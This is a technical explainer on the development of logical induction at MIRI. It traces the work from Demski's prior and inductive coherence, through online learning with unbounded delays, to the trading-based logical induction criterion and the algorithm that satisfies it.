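Garrabrant explained the cause of such failures in *The Two-Update Problem*. Suppose A and B are short sentences and the reasoner adds "A or B" to its axioms. Short sentences account for most of the score, so the reasoner does best by keeping P(A) and P(B) just above one half, say at 0.51. Then P(A and B) = 0.51 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. If the four combinations of A and B were equally likely beforehand, learning "A or B", which follows from "A and B", has lowered the probability of "A and B" from 0.25 to 0.02.

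Demski's prior cannot fail in this way. Suppose his process runs twice with the same random draws, the second time with some consequence C of B as an extra axiom. If the first run ends with B in its theory, that theory also contains C, so nothing the run kept contradicts C, and the second run keeps exactly the same sentences. Every run that ended with B still does, so adding C cannot lower P(B).

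### Arbitrary until the proof arrives

Convergence alone guarantees very little about the probabilities on any particular day. Suppose a program gives every sentence probability one half until it finds a proof or a disproof. Its probability for any theorem converges to 1. But if the nth theorem in a list takes more than n days to prove, the program still gives that theorem one half on day n. This holds for every n, however obvious the pattern in the list. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner like this might not assign sensible probabilities to a computation's output until after running it, which defeats the purpose of assigning them.

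Demski hoped his approximations would do better than this by tending to raise the probability of a general claim as its instances were confirmed, even if its proof was too long to find. But he could not make this precise, and he conceded that even in the limit, the probability of a general claim need not approach 1 as more instances are confirmed.

Participants in a MIRI workshop found a more specific problem, which Hahn wrote up. Suppose a reasoner learns that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, and knows nothing else about Q. It should give Q(n) a probability of about 0.9 for an arbitrary n in that range. According to a comment on *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, Demski's prior gives about 0.5. The process draws "Q(n)" and "not Q(n)" about equally often. Because the 90% rule allows 10⁹⁹ exceptions, it almost never constrains the sentences drawn early.

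One commenter disputed the calculation with an example of three sentences, a, b and c, exactly one of which is true. The commenter took the eight combinations of truth values as equally likely and discarded the five that break this rule, which gives each sentence probability 1/3. The write-up's author replied that the order of the draws matters. If a is much shorter than b and c, and the rule is also short, the process usually decides a by a fair toss before it reaches b or c. P(a) is then about 1/2, and b and c share the rest. The commenter's method is right when all the sentences are alike, but Demski's process tends to draw short sentences earlier, so the objection to his prior seems to stand.

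The example also shows that a reasoner can learn a sentence in two ways, by conditioning on it with Bayes' theorem or by adding it to the axioms and starting again. Demski wrote in *The Two-Update Problem Part 1* that the two updates seemed to differ for every prior he and Garrabrant had come up with. A newly proved sentence acts like a new axiom, so these priors did not learn from proofs as they would from other evidence.

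### Inductive coherence

The generalised Benford test concerns sentences that have a proof or disproof. Once a program handles those correctly, its coherence in the limit depends on how it handles the independent ones. But as Garrabrant wrote in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, one can't simply use a different method for each kind, because no program can tell which sentences are independent.

In the summer of 2015 he therefore set an intermediate goal, which he called uniform coherence and later renamed inductive coherence. It applies to a program M that outputs a probability Mₙ(A) for each sentence A on each day n. The lists of sentences in the definition are ones that some program can write out in polynomial time, and M has to be right about the nth sentence by day n, without waiting for its proof. M is *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions:

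1. **Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0**, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as "0 = 1".
2. **Mₙ(Aₙ) converges whenever each Aₙ provably implies Aₙ₊₁.** For example, let Aₙ be "some even number from 4 to n is not the sum of two primes". A counterexample up to n is also one up to n + 1, so M's answers may not swing up and down forever.
3. **Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1 whenever exactly one of the three sentences is provably true for each n.** Take a program f that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The sentences could be "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) has no output". M has to make its answers fit together even if it has no time to run f(n).

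The third condition is the most restrictive. If every Aₙ is a theorem, then exactly one of Aₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so Mₙ(Aₙ) must approach 1, however fast the proofs grow in length. This rules out the program that assigns a probability of one half to a sentence until it finds a proof.

With the second condition, it also follows that if the sentences A₁, A₂, … on a list exclude each other, Mₙ(Aₙ) converges to 0. Let Dₙ be "at least one of A₁ to Aₙ is true". Each Dₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(Dₙ) converges to some number p, and the probability of "not Dₙ" converges to 1 − p. Exactly one of Dₙ₋₁, Aₙ and "not Dₙ" is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit. The first and last converge to p and 1 − p, so the probability of Aₙ converges to 0.

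A single sentence repeated forever is also a list that a program can write out quickly. The conditions therefore cover individual sentences too, and they imply that M's final probabilities are coherent.

One reader of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* worried that the definition demanded belief in every true sentence, which would be impossible. Garrabrant answered by distinguishing a list of sentences from a general claim. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves each sentence of the form "PA has no contradiction with a proof of length up to n", so M's probabilities along this list must approach 1. But PA cannot prove the general claim "PA is consistent", and its probability may stay below 1 forever.

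### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Garrabrant posted his first definition on 14 August 2015. On 23 August he posted a proof that some program satisfies a revised version. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, did most of the work on the proof. It used a version of Demski's prior that Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had modified the year before to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, which may be infinite, and the process keeps either the whole list or none of it. A short program can print an infinite pattern, so the process tends to add simple patterns early and all at once.

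In the version Garrabrant and colleagues published, M draws 2ⁿ random programs on day n and runs each for 2ⁿ steps. It keeps a program's list unless a proof of length up to 2ⁿ shows that the list contradicts what M has kept so far. It also rejects a collection if adding A and adding "not A" would each lead to such a contradiction. Mₙ(A) is the exact probability that A is included, averaged over all possible draws. On day 3 the draw is 8 strings of 8 bits, so there are already 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, cases to average.

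To see why a list of theorems is eventually accepted, suppose a 20-bit program prints it. About one draw in a million starts with those 20 bits, so the program turns up within the first 10 million draws with probability above 99.9%. Only programs drawn earlier can block it, by getting false sentences accepted first. There are never more than 10 million of these, while the search for contradictions gets longer every day. Eventually the search rules out every earlier list that contradicts the axioms, and the theorems are accepted.

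The third condition builds on this. Some program prints "exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true" for every n, and M accepts these sentences because they are all theorems. Programs that print only Aₙ, or only "not Aₙ", need about 2 log₂ n extra bits to specify n, so each draw has about a 1/n² chance of producing one. With 2ⁿ draws, M is almost certain to encounter both and keep one of them. The same is true of Bₙ and Cₙ. Because M detects short contradictions, it keeps exactly one of the three sentences in almost every draw, and their probabilities sum to nearly 1.

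The first condition holds because "not ⊥" is a theorem. For the second, if each Aₙ implies the next, the sentences are either all false, or false up to some point and true from then on. For each possible switching point, a program can print the list with the false sentences negated. M's answers converge given any one switching point, and so does their weighted average.

### Experts that can sleep

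Garrabrant's cleaner algorithm of November 2015 was based on sleeping experts. An *expert* here is any rule that assigns probabilities. A forecaster averages the experts' probabilities by weight, and after each outcome it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. In the standard version with sleeping experts, the forecaster averages only the experts that are awake, and after updating their weights it rescales them so that their total stays the same. The weight of an expert that sleeps through a question doesn't change.

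Suppose one expert, a generalist, assigns every sentence probability 0.5, and another, a specialist, predicts only on the Benford sentences and assigns each of them 0.301. With equal weights, the forecaster assigns the next Benford sentence 0.4005. If that sentence is false, the specialist had assigned the outcome 0.699 and the generalist 0.5, so their shares of the weight become about 58% and 42%. Over many such sentences, the specialist comes to dominate the forecasts for Benford sentences, and it has no influence on the others. BenfordLearner had to search through pairs of programs for the right class of sentences, but here each expert's class is already specified.

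Garrabrant soon devised a stronger version of the Benford test, and this algorithm failed it. He solved that version in January 2016 using a lemma by Jessica Taylor, also of MIRI. The two wrote up the work with Nate Soares as *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*.

### When the answers come too late

In online learning, a forecaster makes predictions one at a time and learns from the outcomes. Most methods assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, or at least within some fixed delay. This assumption fails for a forecaster that predicts ever larger computations, because the delays keep growing. The forecaster may have to predict thousands of other computations before one finishes.

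Garrabrant and colleagues studied this problem with random outcomes, because the right probabilities are then clear. They showed that long delays can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. In their example, the environment tosses a fair coin and uses the result once, tosses a second coin and uses that result 10 times, tosses a third and uses that result 100 times, and so on. A forecaster must make all its predictions about a coin before learning how that coin landed. The best possible forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" always gives heads a probability of 1, so its squared error is 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The totals below are for one possible run of tosses.

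| Coins tossed so far | Latest result | Predictions so far | Total error of the best forecaster | Total error of the gambler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Tails (all three) | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | Tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |
| 6 | Heads | 111,111 | 27,777.75 | 10,111 |

Each coin counts for more than all the earlier ones combined, so the lead switches between a gambler who always bets on heads and one who always bets on tails whenever the result changes. The usual measure of success is *regret*, the forecaster's total error minus that of the best expert in hindsight. Ordinary methods aim to bring the average regret per prediction down to zero. This is impossible with these two gamblers as experts, because no forecaster can guess every new coin correctly. Giving later predictions less weight would help in this environment, but the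 same weighting would fail in one that repeats the kth coin 10 to the power 10ᵏ times.

Their algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), compares experts only on predictions spaced far enough apart that it learns the outcome of each before counting the next. Each coin therefore counts at most once, and the gambler's average error of 0.5 per coin soon looks worse than 0.25. EvOp makes this comparison for every pair of experts that disagree noticeably, adds a handicap for experts further down its list, and copies the expert whose worst comparison is the least bad. Experts may abstain here too.

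By the main theorem, the gap between EvOp's error and an expert's error approaches zero on any subsequence of outcomes where that expert is in EvOp's list and always gives the best possible prediction, provided every outcome in the subsequence eventually becomes known. The proof has the same outline as the one for BenfordLearner. An optimal expert's score stays bounded, while the score of any expert who keeps disagreeing with it grows without limit.

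Convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose the outcome of a prediction made at step n arrives at step 10ⁿ. EvOp can count predictions at steps 1, 10 and 10¹⁰, and then has to wait until step 10 to the power 10¹⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". If some of the computations never finish, there is no bound.

### Sentences that never get an answer

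Endless delays were also a problem for the Benford test. *Benford Test with Gaps* suggests that stopping at the first unsettled sentence, as BenfordLearner does, hindered coherence, and proposes a test that allows for undecidable sentences.

Suppose no fast program can distinguish a list of sentences from one in which each sentence is randomly provable with probability p, disprovable with probability q, and undecidable otherwise. An algorithm passes the test with gaps if the probabilities it assigns to the sentences get arbitrarily close to the interval from p to 1 − q. If p and q are both 1/3, any probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 are acceptable. The post's author knew of no algorithm that passed.

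The post contains a proof that no algorithm can always meet the stronger requirement that its probabilities converge to p/(p + q), the fraction of true sentences among those that get an answer. Suppose an algorithm M does, and start with a list that has a third of each kind. Replace the nth sentence, Aₙ, with "Aₙ, or M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times", where the outputs are M's answers on the new list.

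- If M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, the added clause is false for all but finitely many n. The list still has a third of each kind, so M must converge to 1/2. But then it goes below 3/5 infinitely often.
- If M goes below 3/5 infinitely often, the added clause is true for every n, and running M for long enough proves it. Every sentence on the list is now a theorem, so M must converge to 1, which it cannot do if it keeps dropping below 3/5.

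(The post puts the required limit in the second case at 2/3, which leads to the same contradiction.) The argument works because sentences can refer to the algorithm evaluating them. The argument does not affect the weaker test, which allows an algorithm to output 0.62 on the original list and 1 on a list of theorems.

### Two solved halves

In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented inductive coherence and the work on delays as solutions to separate parts of the problem. The first part is to recognise logical relations before running a program, for example that it cannot output both an odd and an even number. The second is to recognise frequencies, for example that about one in ten digits of pi is a 7.

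Inductive coherence lacked the second ability. Nothing in its three conditions pushes the probability of "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7" towards 10%. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, with a proof sketch, that the modified Demski prior probably cannot learn frequencies even from plain data. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands on heads 30% of the time. Programs that predict every toss are eliminated when they make mistakes, so their combined weight shrinks by a constant factor per toss, on average. A program that predicts nothing until toss N can't be eliminated before then, and its weight is reduced only for the bits needed to specify N. After 100 tosses, the first group typically has at most about 10⁻²⁶ of its weight left, while specifying N multiplies a program's weight by around 1/10,000. The programs that are just starting to predict therefore dominate,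 and their predictions don't reflect the earlier tosses. The paper does not rule out that programs which predict only some of the tosses could solve this problem, but it treats that as very unlikely.

EvOp lacked the first ability. It might give "this program halts and outputs 1" and its negation probabilities whose sum is far from 1. Its theorem also requires an optimal expert, so it does not apply when the best available expert is merely good. And the theorem is about random outcomes, whereas a digit of pi is fixed. To extend it to fixed sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues needed to define what it means for such a sequence to look random to every polynomial-time expert, and they did not have a satisfactory definition.

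MIRI reported that the methods for one half of the problem did not seem to help with the other. It left open whether a single algorithm could do both, although Garrabrant had already come up with his idea while walking to work.

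## The trading criterion that joined the two goals

Garrabrant approached both halves of the problem by imagining a gambler who has a finite amount of money, sees the reasoner's probabilities every day, and may bet at those odds at any time. One kind of gambler can win without limit if the probabilities fail the Benford test, and another kind can if they do not converge to coherent values. If no gambler can win without limit against a reasoner, its probabilities therefore pass the Benford test and converge to coherent values.

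He told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Jessica Taylor was the first to suggest that the bets should vary continuously with the probabilities, which guarantees that suitable probabilities exist. Garrabrant compares this to a technique for reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that predict programs that can consult those same devices. That day, the two of them proved that some sequence of probabilities withstands every continuous gambler, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both properties.

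The group spent the next six months mainly tidying the theory, since the first algorithm already had nearly all the properties in the long paper. In a slide talk on the work, Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, credited Garrabrant with the core idea and added that he had not expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade.

### Prices and proofs

A *pricing* is a computable rule that gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence, like a ticket in the Dutch book example, is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as the sentence's probability. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. Pₙ(A) is the price of sentence A on day n.

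Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, in which the reasoner fills in one column of prices a day. They want the prices written down because it is hard to say what someone "already knows". Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum. The spreadsheet contains only what the reasoner has worked out so far.

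A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that releases a finite list of sentences Dₙ on each day n, where each list includes the one before. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. One can also imagine the process as mathematicians adding computer-checked proofs to a public database. The aim is for the market's prices to become accurate before the proofs arrive.

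A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if it respects words like "and", "or" and "not". If A is true and B is false in such a world, then "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. But simple equations and sentences that begin with "there is" count as indivisible, so such a world may give them any truth values, and some make "1 + 1 = 2" false.

Deduction rules out more of these worlds as proofs arrive. PC(Dₙ) is the set of worlds that remain on day n, which are the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in Dₙ is true. The indivisible sentences can be treated as bare numbers. For example, the deductive process might output that #92305 or #19666 is true and that #8517 is false, without indicating what any of them is about.

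### Orders that depend on prices

The order "3A − 2B" means buying 3 shares of A and selling 2 shares of B. If A costs $0.40 and B costs $0.30, the purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in $0.60, for a net cost of $0.60. Traders may sell shares they do not own, but they then owe $1 per share if the sentence is true.

A *trading strategy* for day n is an order in which formulas replace the fixed numbers of shares. The formulas can refer to any price up to and including day n. They can use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that is at least 1. All of these are continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes an order jump. For example, max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)) gives 0.3 shares if A cost 50 cents on day 6 and B costs 20 cents on day 7, and zero if A was cheaper.

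One strategy in the long paper compares the prices of A and "not not A", which mean the same thing. It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, and that number equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 55 cents, it buys 0.15 shares of A for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not A" for 8.25 cents. The payouts cancel in every world, so it keeps 2.25 cents.

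This strategy requires no opinion about whether A is true. The experts in EvOp had to state a probability or abstain, so an expert that knew only how two sentences were related could not express that knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between their method and earlier ways of combining experts. Bets can express knowledge of both frequencies and logical relations, so a single system can handle both.

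A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies T₁, T₂, …, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out Tₙ in time polynomial in n. This limit applies only to writing the formulas, and the prices that go into them may take far longer to compute.

### What it means to exploit a market

Let Tᵢ(A) be the number of shares of A that a trader buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. Let W(A) be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth on day n, according to W, is the sum of

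Tᵢ(A) · (W(A) − Pᵢ(A))

over all sentences A and all days i up to n. Each term is the payout minus the price, multiplied by the number of shares.

In an example from the long paper, a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. (The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.) The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Its value depends on the world:

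| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Payout | Net worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | $3 | +$0.53 |
| True | False | $4 | +$1.53 |
| False | True | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| False | False | −$3 | −$5.47 |

At first, all four rows count. Once the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2", only the first two do, and the trader is ahead whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

A trader *exploits* a market, relative to a deductive process, if its possible net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values are its net worth on each day n in each world in PC(Dₙ).

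The *logical induction criterion* says that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100, the trader's largest possible loss is $49.50, on day 99, when some remaining worlds still make its shares worthless. The release rules out those worlds, so on day 100 the trader is $50 ahead in every remaining world. It gains another 50 cents each day after that, so it exploits the market.

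A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears in the deductive process, at least one of A and B is true in every remaining world. The shares are then worth at least $10, for a gain of at least $5. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. A rule that counted only cash paid out on proved sentences would not count this gain, because neither share ever pays.

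Garrabrant and colleagues used a simpler case in an August 2016 draft. If A and "not A" always cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy one share of each every day, paying 80 cents for a pair worth a dollar. The draft's definition of a world did not yet include the meaning of "not", so this trader had to wait for deduction to rule out the worlds in which both sentences were false. The final definitions exclude those worlds, so the profit is guaranteed from the first day.

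### The gambler who knows a frequency

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of sentences that will each eventually be proved or disproved. Suppose also that 30% of them are true, roughly as in the Benford test, and that the list is *pseudorandom*. In the long paper, this means that no efficient method of selecting infinitely many sentences from the list, even one that uses the market's prices, yields a different long-run frequency of true sentences. The method may give a sentence fractional weight. Unlike the definition of an irreducible pattern, this one does not require the frequency to converge at any particular speed.

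Suppose that on infinitely many days n, the market prices the nth sentence below 20 cents. The trader buys nothing at 25 cents or more and buys its full allowance at 20 cents or less. Between those prices it buys part of the allowance, which keeps the strategy continuous.

The trader's allowance is one share minus whatever it holds in unsettled sentences. Checking whether a sentence is settled could take too long, so on day n the trader runs each check for only n steps and treats the sentence as unsettled if the check does not finish. The trader may therefore wait much longer than necessary before buying again, but it never has more than one share at risk.

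The trader's purchases are an efficient selection from the list, so by the definition of pseudorandomness, about 30% of the shares it buys must pay out. After it has bought 1,000 shares for at most $250, it can expect about $300 back. Bad luck at the start can put it behind, but only by a finite amount, because the proportion of winning shares converges to 30% and so eventually stays above 25%. As it keeps buying, its profit grows without bound.

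If the price is too high infinitely often, a similar trader profits by selling. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must therefore converge to 30 cents. One of the infinitely many possible traders has the right frequency built in, and the market fails the criterion if that trader can exploit it.

### The gambler who spots incoherence

The second gambler profits when prices converge to incoherent values. In their proof, Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of Gaifman's conditions. The third condition requires that if sentences A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

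Suppose a program f outputs a single number on the input 7, and the prices have settled as follows:

- "f(7) = 0" costs 30 cents.
- "f(7) = 1" costs 40 cents.
- "f(7) = 0 or f(7) = 1" costs 60 cents.

The trader buys one share of the "or" sentence for 60 cents and sells one share of each of the others for 70 cents in total. If the output is 0 or 1, the trader receives $1 and owes $1. Otherwise it receives and owes nothing. Either way it keeps 10 cents, and it can make the same trade every day. If the "or" sentence costs more than 70 cents, it makes the opposite trade.

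For each of the other two conditions, the trader needs to trade shares of only one sentence. If a theorem's price settles at 95 cents, the trader buys a share every day and gains 5 cents each time. If a disproved sentence's price settles at 5 cents, the trader sells a share every day for the same gain.

Each of these traders has to wait until the prices have nearly converged and the deductive process has released the relevant logical facts. It doesn't need to calculate when to start, because there is some day s by which both things have happened, and some program has the number s written into it. The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including that one, even if nobody could identify it in advance.

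### Why a trader's losses must be bounded

A trader can also exploit a market whose prices never settle. Suppose the price of A keeps falling to 40 cents and rising to 60 cents. A trader that holds at most one share can buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time while never risking more than 40. A logical inductor's prices must therefore converge.

The same plan fails if the trader keeps raising its stake. Suppose it buys and sells 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. It makes $2 on the first round and $20 on the second. But once it has bought 1,000 shares for $400, it is $378 behind in any world where A is false. In the next round it could be $3,778 behind. Every completed round makes money, but the trader's possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

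Without the lower bound, hardly any sensible market could meet the criterion. Suppose a sentence A is independent of the axioms and its price stays at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share of A every day has unlimited gains in the worlds where A is true and unlimited losses in the worlds where it is false, and both kinds of world remain possible forever. The unlimited gains alone would then count as exploiting the market, even though the trader is only betting on A and the price is reasonable.

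The other half of the definition is more open to dispute, because a trader needs unlimited gains in only one world to exploit the market. Suppose the axioms say nothing about the sentences C₁, C₂, C₃, …, and a market treats them as tosses of a fair coin. It prices "the first k are all true" at 1/2ᵏ dollars. A trader can buy one such share for every k for less than $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, every share is worth $1 and the trader's worth grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though the market's prices give that world probability zero.

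A market can avoid exploitation here by reserving some probability for the simple pattern "always true", and Garrabrant and colleagues consider this openness to simple patterns a virtue. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes a harder case, in which the lucky world has no finite description. The post argues that the definition is too strict, because even a market that used a logical inductor's final prices every day would fail the criterion. One of its proposed repairs would count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The complaint seems reasonable, but it does not affect the two gamblers above, whose profits do not depend on one lucky world.

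### Why only released proofs count

The criterion uses the worlds consistent with the finite list Dₙ because a program can check a finite set of truth values against that list. A reasoner can therefore work out on any given day how much a trader could have gained or lost. No program can tell in general which worlds are consistent with the whole theory, even though only those worlds can be real.

The choice also affects which traders count as successful. Suppose a market prices every sentence on a list of theorems at 90 cents, and the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2ⁿ. A trader buys one share of the nth theorem on each day n. By day 1,000 the deductive process has proved only 9 of these theorems, and the other 991 shares could still turn out worthless. The trader is making 10 cents a day if judged by the whole theory, but if judged by the proofs so far, its worst-case loss is about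 $891 and will keep growing without limit.

A patient trader waits for each share to settle before buying another. It buys on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and makes 10 cents each time a proof arrives. It doesn't make its fifth profit until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The trader still exploits the market, because the definition sets no deadline, but a market could keep making this mistake for an extremely long time before the trader's gains became noticeable. EvOp had the same weakness.

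### How much computing time traders get

Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework does not depend on it. Limiting traders to about n² steps would give a less demanding criterion, which a faster market could satisfy, while allowing them more than polynomial time would give a stricter one.

The convenience comes from the fact that substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. If a program can write out a list of sentences in polynomial time, another can write out every second sentence, or only those at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A market that learns to price the nth sentence correctly by day n, on every such list, therefore also learns to price the n²th sentence correctly by day n, so it makes little difference which sentence one checks on which day.

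*Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, by one of the long paper's authors, later called the choice "rather arbitrary" and gave a theorem that makes it matter even less. The prices of a polynomial-time logical inductor on certain days, spaced further and further apart, form a logical inductor for exponential-time traders. This is because a polynomial in 2ⁿ is exponential in n, so traders on widely spaced days have far more time relative to the number of days counted.

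But there has to be some limit on a trader's computing time. Take the sentence "the market prices this sentence below 50 cents on day n". A trader with unlimited time could run the market's program to find the price in advance. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader buys a share and gains more than 50 cents. Otherwise the sentence is false, and the trader sells a share for at least 50 cents and owes nothing. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the trader's order is a fixed number by the time it trades. If the trader waited for each bet to settle before making the next, it would exploit any computable market whose deductive process eventually settles such sentences.

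The same argument applies to a market that can calculate these prices in polynomial time, because an efficiently computable trader could then calculate them too. A logical inductor must therefore take more than polynomial time to calculate its prices, even though it only has to avoid exploitation by polynomial-time traders.

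## The algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market can meet the criterion by giving an algorithm for one, the "logical induction algorithm" (LIA). Given any deductive process, LIA outputs a finite list of prices each day, and any sentence not on the list has a price of zero.

LIA has to take traders' orders into account when it chooses today's prices, but those orders depend on the prices. Traders submit their orders as formulas, so LIA can calculate what each of them would buy and sell at any prices it might set. It uses these calculations to find prices at which the traders have almost nothing to gain.

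LIA has three parts. MarketMaker finds prices that a given trader cannot exploit, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one, so that MarketMaker only has to set prices against one trader.

### Why orders must not jump

Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", like the one that a trader with unlimited time could exploit. Suppose a trader, without any advance calculation, buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. It gains at least 50 cents whatever the price is. No price clears the market, because the trader buys or sells a share at every price.

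The continuity rule excludes this trader. A trader that obeys the rule might buy one share at 40 cents or less, sell one share at 60 cents or more, and change its order linearly in between, reaching zero at 50 cents. It therefore gains nothing at 50 cents, even though χ is false at that price. A more sensitive trader could switch from buying to selling between 49.9 and 50.1 cents, but its order would also be zero at some price in that range.

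Garrabrant and colleagues compare the rule to seeing prices with limited precision, since every trader ignores price changes below a certain size. They later prove that a logical inductor's prices for a list of such sentences converge to 50 cents.

The argument for a single price appeared earlier in *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), which studied a game in which a forecaster announces the probability of an event and a gambler bets at those odds. Before each round, the gambler must reveal how its stake will depend on the forecast, and the stake must vary continuously with the forecast. If the stake is zero at some probability, the forecaster announces that probability. Otherwise, the gambler bets on the event at every probability or against it at every probability, and the forecaster announces 1 or 0 respectively. The gambler's money does not increase in any of these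 cases.

The game also has a counterpart to χ, a sequence Dawid constructed in which each event happens if and only if its forecast is below 0.5, so every forecast is badly wrong. Vovk and colleagues showed that their forecasts for this sequence converge to 0.5, where no continuous test can detect the error.

In their game, the gambler bets on one event at a time and learns the outcome at the end of the round. LIA has to price many related sentences at once, and some of them will never be settled.

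### MarketMaker: prices for one trader

MarketMaker takes the day n, one order written as formulas, and the prices from earlier days. It outputs prices for the sentences in the order so that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from the order in any world. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and about a tenth of a cent on day 10.

MarketMaker can't set these prices one at a time, because an order for A may depend on the price of B. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) compares this to cross-elasticity of demand, the economists' term for how demand for one good responds to the price of another.

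The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule for adjusting prices. For each sentence, add the number of shares the trader would buy to the current price, or subtract the number it would sell. If the result is below 0 or above 1, replace it with 0 or 1. (Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but the proof only needs the direction of the change.) This rule leaves a price unchanged in three cases:

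- The trader does not trade the sentence.
- The trader buys it, and the price is already $1. A share never pays more than that, so the trader can't gain.
- The trader sells it, and the price is already zero. The trader receives nothing, so again it can't gain.

If the rule leaves every price unchanged, the trader can't profit in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. A list of k prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and any continuous rule that maps the cube into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The adjustment rule is continuous because the orders are. With one price, the graph of the rule is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the new price equals the old one. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* contains a similar result for forecasts with many parts.

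Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the point, and applying the rule repeatedly can fail. For the trader who stops at 50 cents, a starting price of 49 cents becomes 59 cents, then alternates between zero and $1 forever. MarketMaker therefore searches through all possible lists of fractions between 0 and 1 by brute force. For each list, it calculates the trader's gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, and it stops at the first list for which the largest gain is within the limit.

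MarketMaker allows a small gain because the exact answer might not be a fraction. Suppose a trader's order at price p is 0.5 − p² shares. The trader stops trading at the square root of 0.5, about 70.71 cents, which is not a fraction. At 70 cents, the trader buys 0.01 shares and gains at most 0.3 cents. This is acceptable up to day 8, when the limit is about 0.39 cents. On day 9 the limit drops below 0.2 cents, so MarketMaker needs a closer price, such as 70.7 cents. By continuity, all fractions close enough to the exact answer pass the test, so the search always ends.

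Fletcher (2017) writes in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* that the trader buys only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and sells only at prices below 2⁻ⁿ. This is slightly stronger than what Garrabrant and colleagues prove. Their limit applies to the total gain, so the trader could still buy 0.01 shares at 70 cents.

The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1, however many days pass. If MarketMaker sets the prices against a trader every day, that trader's net worth stays below $1 in every world, so it can't exploit the market.

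### Budgeter: a limit on losses

This would be enough if there were only one trader. With several, adding their orders together could let one trader's losses hide another's gains. If one trader makes $1 a day and another loses $2 a day, the combination loses $1 a day, so it does not exploit the market even though the first trader does.

Budgeter prevents this by limiting a trader's total losses to b dollars, where b is a whole number. It takes the trader's orders up to today, the earlier prices, and the sentences released by the deductive process, and it outputs a version of today's order that the trader can afford.

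Suppose a trader with a $1 budget has made no trades and tries to buy ten shares of A at 40 cents each. The order costs $4, and the trader would lose all of it if A were false. That loss would be four times its budget, so Budgeter divides the order by four, and the trader buys two and a half shares for $1.

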